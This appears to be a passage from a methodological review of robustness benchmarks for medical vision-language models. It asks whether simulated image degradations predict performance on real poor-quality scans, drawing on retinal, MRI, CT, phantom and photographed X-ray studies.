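A medical vision-language model has an image encoder, which turns the picture into numbers, and a fusion part, which combines these numbers with the text. A drop in accuracy could start in either. In the quality-rating study, pixelation moved the models' internal encodings of the images about eight times as far, on average, as brightness changes did, in line with its larger effect on the ratings.

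*Beyond Accuracy* (ICML 2026) examines what accuracy leaves out in medical question answering. It compares several encoders, then several fusion methods, on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD. The choice of encoder alone changed the robustness drop by up to 25% and calibration by up to 12%, so the paper recommends choosing the encoder carefully before comparing fusion methods.

The fusion tests altered the image, the text or the relation between them. Mismatches between image and text reduced accuracy and answer consistency the most. Benchmarks that degrade only the image would miss much of this weakness. Performance fell more the further the combined representation moved, with a rank correlation of 0.79. This fits the results of Wani and colleagues if movement in the representation predicts the average loss fairly well but not what happens to a single answer. The correlation does not prove that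 the movement causes the loss, since a severe change to the input would increase both.

Attention-based fusion methods, which let each part of the text draw on each part of the image, mixed the two more thoroughly and made it harder to tell where a failure began. Most current vision-language models use attention this way. To test whether the encoder caused a failure, researchers would have to replace it, retrain the connection to the language model and repeat the degradation test. The large medical benchmarks compare finished models, which differ in encoder, fusion and training data at once.

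## Do simulated degradations predict results on real poor-quality images?

Two of the benchmark studies also tested models on images with real faults. Liu and colleagues used 2,000 such images to check their simulations and concluded that their benchmark, MedQ-Deg, reliably indicates how models rank in the clinic. Cheng and colleagues tested their models on real retinal photographs of varying quality. Neither study reports having both a good and a poor image of the same patient, so neither can show that a simulated accuracy drop matches a real one.

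### Overlap on a feature map

Liu and colleagues ran 2,000 simulated and 2,000 real degraded images through BiomedCLIP's image encoder, which turns each image into a long list of numbers. They used t-SNE to plot these lists as points on a flat map, where similar images tend to sit close together. Simulated and real images of the same modality landed in the same clusters. They take this as confirmation that the simulated degradation resembles real degradation.

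The map would probably look much the same even if the simulations were poor. The dots separate by modality first, because an ultrasound image differs far more from a tissue slide than a clean X-ray does from a noisy one. The map also lacks a control, a third set of dots for clean images. If clean images fell into the same clusters, the overlap would not be evidence about artefacts. The project's *Benchmark Results* page has a version of the map coloured by degradation type, but its caption gives no measure of overlap either.

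Noise reduced BiomedCLIP's accuracy on chest X-rays to chance level, so its features respond to image damage, and a test within one modality could be informative. Researchers could train a simple classifier on these features to distinguish real poor-quality X-rays from simulated ones, then test it on new images. Accuracy near 50% would be much better evidence of similarity than a shared cluster.

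Qiu, Kan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models Against Image Corruptions*, made a comparison that includes clean images, using everyday photographs. They added motion blur to 4,913 sharp photographs from RealBlur, a collection that also has really blurred ones. They then measured how far apart the three sets were with the Fréchet inception distance (FID):

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1 \Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

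Here $\mu$ is the average of a set's feature lists, and $\Sigma$ describes how the features vary together. Two sets with the same $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ have a distance of 0.

| Sets compared | FID |
|---|---|
| Real blur and simulated blur | 15.9 |
| Sharp and real blur | 22.9 |
| Sharp and simulated blur | 26.8 |

Qiu and colleagues call simulated blur a faithful approximation of real blur, though they acknowledge that the gap between simulated and real degradation remains uncertain. "Faithful" seems generous, because photographs with simulated blur are still about 70% as far from really blurred photographs as sharp ones are. Comparing two random halves of the real blurred set would show how small that distance can get.

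### Rankings by accuracy

For their second check, Liu and colleagues asked models 2,000 questions about real degraded images. They compared the model rankings under mild and severe simulated degradation with those under mild and severe real degradation. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 stayed at the top and DeepSeek-VL2 at the bottom. Only a few models with adjacent ranks swapped places, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and colleagues do not state where the real images came from or who sorted them into mild and severe.

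Ranking all 40 models by overall accuracy gives a different order. InternVL3-78B is first, GPT-5.1 is tenth at L1 and eleventh at L2, and four models rank below DeepSeek-VL2. Ranking by the macro-average over capabilities matches the bottom of the chart but not the top, where it puts Gemini 2.5 Flash above GPT-5.1.

The most likely explanation is that the chart ranks only some of the models by overall accuracy. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both have 62.00% accuracy at L2, so it would not be surprising if they swapped places. The chart would have to leave out at least 14 of the 40 models, including InternVL3-78B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for GPT-5.1 to come second at both levels and DeepSeek-VL2 last. The paper's text does not list the models in the chart.

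Even with all 40 models, agreement between accuracy rankings would be weak evidence about the degradations. Clean accuracy in MedQ-Deg varies by 31 points across models, while the drop at L2 varies by 5.5, so the ranking at L2 largely follows clean accuracy (rank correlation 0.96). Good-quality clinical images might have reproduced that ranking about as well as poor-quality ones.

Ranking models by drop would test the simulations more directly, and it gives a very different order from ranking by accuracy. DeepSeek-VL2 has the sixth-smallest absolute drop at L2, while GPT-5 ranks 23rd and GPT-5.1 ranks 25th. In the invented example below, simulated and real images produce the same ranking by accuracy but opposite rankings by drop.

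| Model | Clean (%) | Simulated (%) | Real (%) | Simulated drop (points) | Real drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75 | 73 | 69 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 65 | 61 | 61 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 55 | 49 | 53 | 6 | 2 |

Calculating the last column requires good-quality versions of the real poor-quality images, and Liu and colleagues mention none. Their check supports using MedQ-Deg to guess which of the charted models will be most accurate on poor-quality clinical images, but not to predict how much accuracy a model will lose.

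Some research on everyday images has the same weakness. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) reports a very strong correlation between performance on simulated degradations and performance on ACDC, a collection of street scenes in conditions such as fog and snow. It concludes that researchers do not need to collect real images. However, better models could score higher on both sets for reasons unrelated to robustness.

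Taori and colleagues avoided this by correlating effective robustness, which subtracts the accuracy expected from a model's clean score. They also left out the standard models they used to fit the expected scores. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes the evidence as mixed. Robustness to simulated blur predicts robustness to real blur well, but in other experiments the usual simulated degradations had no predictive value. Some selections of degradation types also predicted much better than others. If the same is true of medical images, each of MedQ-Deg's 18 types needs its own check.

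### Real retinal photographs

Cheng and colleagues took their real images from DDR, a collection of retinal photographs from 147 hospitals in China. They chose 100 photographs of high quality and 100 of low but usable quality. In each set, half were normal and half had diabetic retinopathy. They counted mild retinopathy as normal because its signs are subtle. They also added 100 photographs that ophthalmologists had labelled ungradable.

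GPT-4o was the most accurate model on the good photographs, at 0.731. Most models did worse on the low-quality ones. MedGemma had the largest drop, with accuracy 41% lower and specificity 77.5% lower than on the good photographs. All models had accuracies between 0.470 and 0.731 on the good photographs, so MedGemma's accuracy fell by 19 to 30 percentage points. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because the difference between two separate sets of 100 photographs has a margin of error of about 13 points.

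Part of this loss may come from MedGemma replying that a photograph was poor instead of giving a diagnosis, which counts as an error at this level. The model got at most 43% of the low-quality photographs right, whereas guessing, or giving the same diagnosis every time, would score about 50%. A score that low is easier to explain if the model often gave this reply. It did so for 78% of the ungradable photographs, the highest rate of any model. The replies that Cheng and colleagues published could show whether it also did so often for the low-quality ones.

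The paper describes the results as similar to those with simulated artefacts, but it includes no retinal photographs with simulated artefacts. Degrading the good-quality photographs with software would have made it possible to check whether the simulation predicted MedGemma's 41% loss.

### Sicker patients, poorer images

The good and poor photographs also come from different patients. Call the patients with good photographs $P_1$ and those with poor photographs $P_2$. The measured difference in accuracy then has two parts:

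$$A_{\text{good}}(P_1) - A_{\text{poor}}(P_2) = \underbrace{A_{\text{good}}(P_1) - A_{\text{good}}(P_2)}_{\text{different patients}} + \underbrace{A_{\text{good}}(P_2) - A_{\text{poor}}(P_2)}_{\text{image quality}}$$

Separating them requires $A_{\text{good}}(P_2)$, the accuracy on good photographs of the second group, and those photographs do not exist.

Serious disease can be much more common among poor-quality images than among good ones. *CalibCause* (2026), which presents a system for grading diabetic retinopathy, quotes figures from an earlier system, QGDR. As image quality fell, the share of cases serious enough for referral rose from 17.4% to 27.8% in the EyeQ image collection and from 28.6% to 81.9% in the DDR collection. The disease itself can cause poor photographs, for instance when advanced retinopathy causes bleeding inside the eye that clouds the view.

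Suppose a model detects 80% of serious cases and correctly clears 60% of the others, regardless of image quality. Its accuracy on DDR would still rise from 65.7% on the good photographs to 76.4% on the poor ones, because serious cases are more common in that group. If the two percentages were reversed, accuracy would fall from 74.3% to 63.6%.

Cheng and colleagues prevented this by using equal numbers of normal and diseased cases in both sets. Severity could still differ between the sets, because the diseased cases range from moderate to proliferative retinopathy. If the low-quality set has more advanced cases, which are usually easier to recognize, the accuracy drop understates the harm from poor image quality.

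Poor images may also come more often from hospitals with older equipment, and those hospitals can differ in other ways. *CalibCause* attributes part of a large drop at a new site to a shift in the boundaries between disease grades, which a small local sample could correct.

The link between illness and image quality is also a reason for a hospital to test real images. A benchmark that degrades images at random removes this link. That makes the cause of an accuracy drop clearer, but it can hide that the errors would fall mostly on the patients who most need a referral.

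### Several faults at once

Real images often have more than one fault. A scan of a restless patient in an old scanner may show ghosting, noise and uneven brightness. Cheng and colleagues list the lack of such combinations as a limitation of their simulated images, and they chose DDR partly because its photographs contain them. MedQ-Deg assigns each degraded item a single type of degradation.

The drop from a combination cannot be worked out from the separate drops. If blur costs 3 points and noise costs 4, the two together may cost less than 7 because they spoil some of the same questions. They may also cost more, if a lesion remains visible under either fault but not under both. To measure this, a benchmark needs four versions of each image: clean, blurred, noisy, and both. The effect of combining the faults is

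$$\text{interaction} = \text{drop}_{\text{both}} - \text{drop}_{\text{blur}} - \text{drop}_{\text{noise}}$$

If the combined drop were 12 points, the interaction would be 5.

The program also has to apply the faults in a realistic order. In a camera, movement blurs the picture before the detector adds noise. If the program adds the noise first, the blur then removes much of it.

### Two scans of the same patient

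Comparing a model's accuracy on good and poor images of the same patients would prevent differences between patients from affecting the result. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested vision-language models on such pairs from a scanner, but researchers in other areas have collected them.

*Removing Motion Artifact in MRI* (2026) reports on 664 patients recruited at three hospitals in China. When staff noticed motion artefacts, they repeated the scan within 30 minutes, so the study had real pairs of degraded and clean scans as well as simulated ones. Two senior radiologists graded severity by what remained visible. A mild artefact leaves landmarks such as the border between grey and white matter clear, while a severe one makes structures such as the brainstem uninterpretable. The study used the pairs to train a model to remove artefacts, but they could also be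 used to test question-answering models. The real pairs would still give a biased sample, because they include only patients who managed to lie still for the second scan.

*DIMA* (2025), also about removing motion artefacts, uses the MR-ART collection of brain scans from 144 people. Each person lay still for one scan and deliberately moved their head during two others. Researchers have also made four simulated versions of each still scan, so the collection already has the clean images, real artefacts and simulated artefacts that a validation study needs. However, deliberate movement differs from the irregular movement of a patient in pain. The scans were also often misaligned, and a slice a few millimetres off could miss a small lesion.

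CT can produce low-dose and full-dose images without misalignment. *75% radiation dose reduction using deep learning reconstruction on low-dose chest CT* used a scanner with two X-ray sources that split the dose 1:3, so a single examination gave both a quarter-dose and a full-dose image for each of 100 patients. The median doses were 0.16 and 0.65 millisieverts. With pairs like these, "low dose" would refer to an actual radiation dose, which it does not in the simulated benchmarks.

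However, the study used different reconstruction methods for the two doses. A benchmark would need to use the same one for both, because changing the reconstruction can affect nodule measurements about as much as lowering the dose. In *Prospective evaluation of deep learning image reconstruction for Lung-RADS*, changing only the reconstruction of a low-dose scan typically changed a lung nodule's measured diameter by between −4.0 and 4.8 mm. Lowering the dose with the reconstruction fixed typically changed it by between −5.0 and 4.0 mm.

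The choice of reconstruction matters less for some tasks. In *Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions*, the choice made no significant difference, at any given dose, to how many lesions two human readers found. With deep-learning reconstruction, the readers found 83.0% of lesions at standard dose, 65.2% at medium dose and 58.9% at low dose.

### Phantoms

A phantom is an artificial body that researchers can scan repeatedly without harming anyone. They place the nodules themselves, so they know the correct answers. *Optimal Dose Levels in Screening Chest CT* compared human readers with detection software on the same phantom. The table shows the share of nodules found. Ground-glass nodules are faint and hazy.

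| Reader | Nodules | Standard dose (%) | Lowest dose (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | solid | 89.7 | 80.6 | 9.1 |
| People | ground-glass | 94.9 | 85.0 | 9.9 |
| Software | solid | 91.4 | 78.6 | 12.8 |
| Software | ground-glass | 59.1 | 20.6 | 38.5 |

The software's loss on solid nodules was not statistically significant, but its loss on ground-glass nodules was about four times that of human readers. People still found 85.0% of the ground-glass nodules at the lowest dose, so most of them were still visible in the images. The software is old, and these figures do not predict how a current model would perform. *Performance Evaluation of Four Deep Learning-Based CAD Systems and Manual Reading* repeats the design with newer systems at three doses. In one of its examples, at the lowest dose, a system missed a solid nodule that was still distinctly visible in a three-dimensional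 view.

Phantoms cannot replace patients for most medical questions. They simulate few diseases and have simple anatomy, and images of them may differ from a model's training data even at full dose.

### Photographs of the same X-ray

The most direct comparison of simulated and real degradation uses photographs of chest X-rays, like those doctors send by phone. *CheXphoto* (2020) contains real photographs, taken in different lighting and locations, and simulated ones. Its validation set has a digital original, a real photograph and a simulated photograph for each of the 234 X-rays, from 200 patients, in the validation set of CheXpert, a large public collection. *Image Projective Transformation Rectification with Synthetic Data* (2022) used the originals and the real photographs to test a method that corrects the distortion from photographing a screen at an angle.

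Researchers could ask a vision-language model the same question about the original, the real photograph and the simulated one, then compare the accuracy drops on the two degraded versions. They could also check whether the model fails the same questions on both. Suppose it answers 200 questions correctly on the originals, then gets 20 of them wrong on the real photographs and 20 wrong on the simulated ones. If the two kinds of failure were unrelated, about 2 questions would be in both groups, and the equal drops would be a coincidence. An overlap of 15 would be strong evidence that the simulation reproduces what makes the real photographs hard.

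If each X-ray has one question and 13% of answers change, 234 X-rays are enough to reliably detect an accuracy drop of about 6.5 points in one model. The result would apply only to photographed X-rays, so testing the effect of scanner faults would still require image pairs from MRI and CT.
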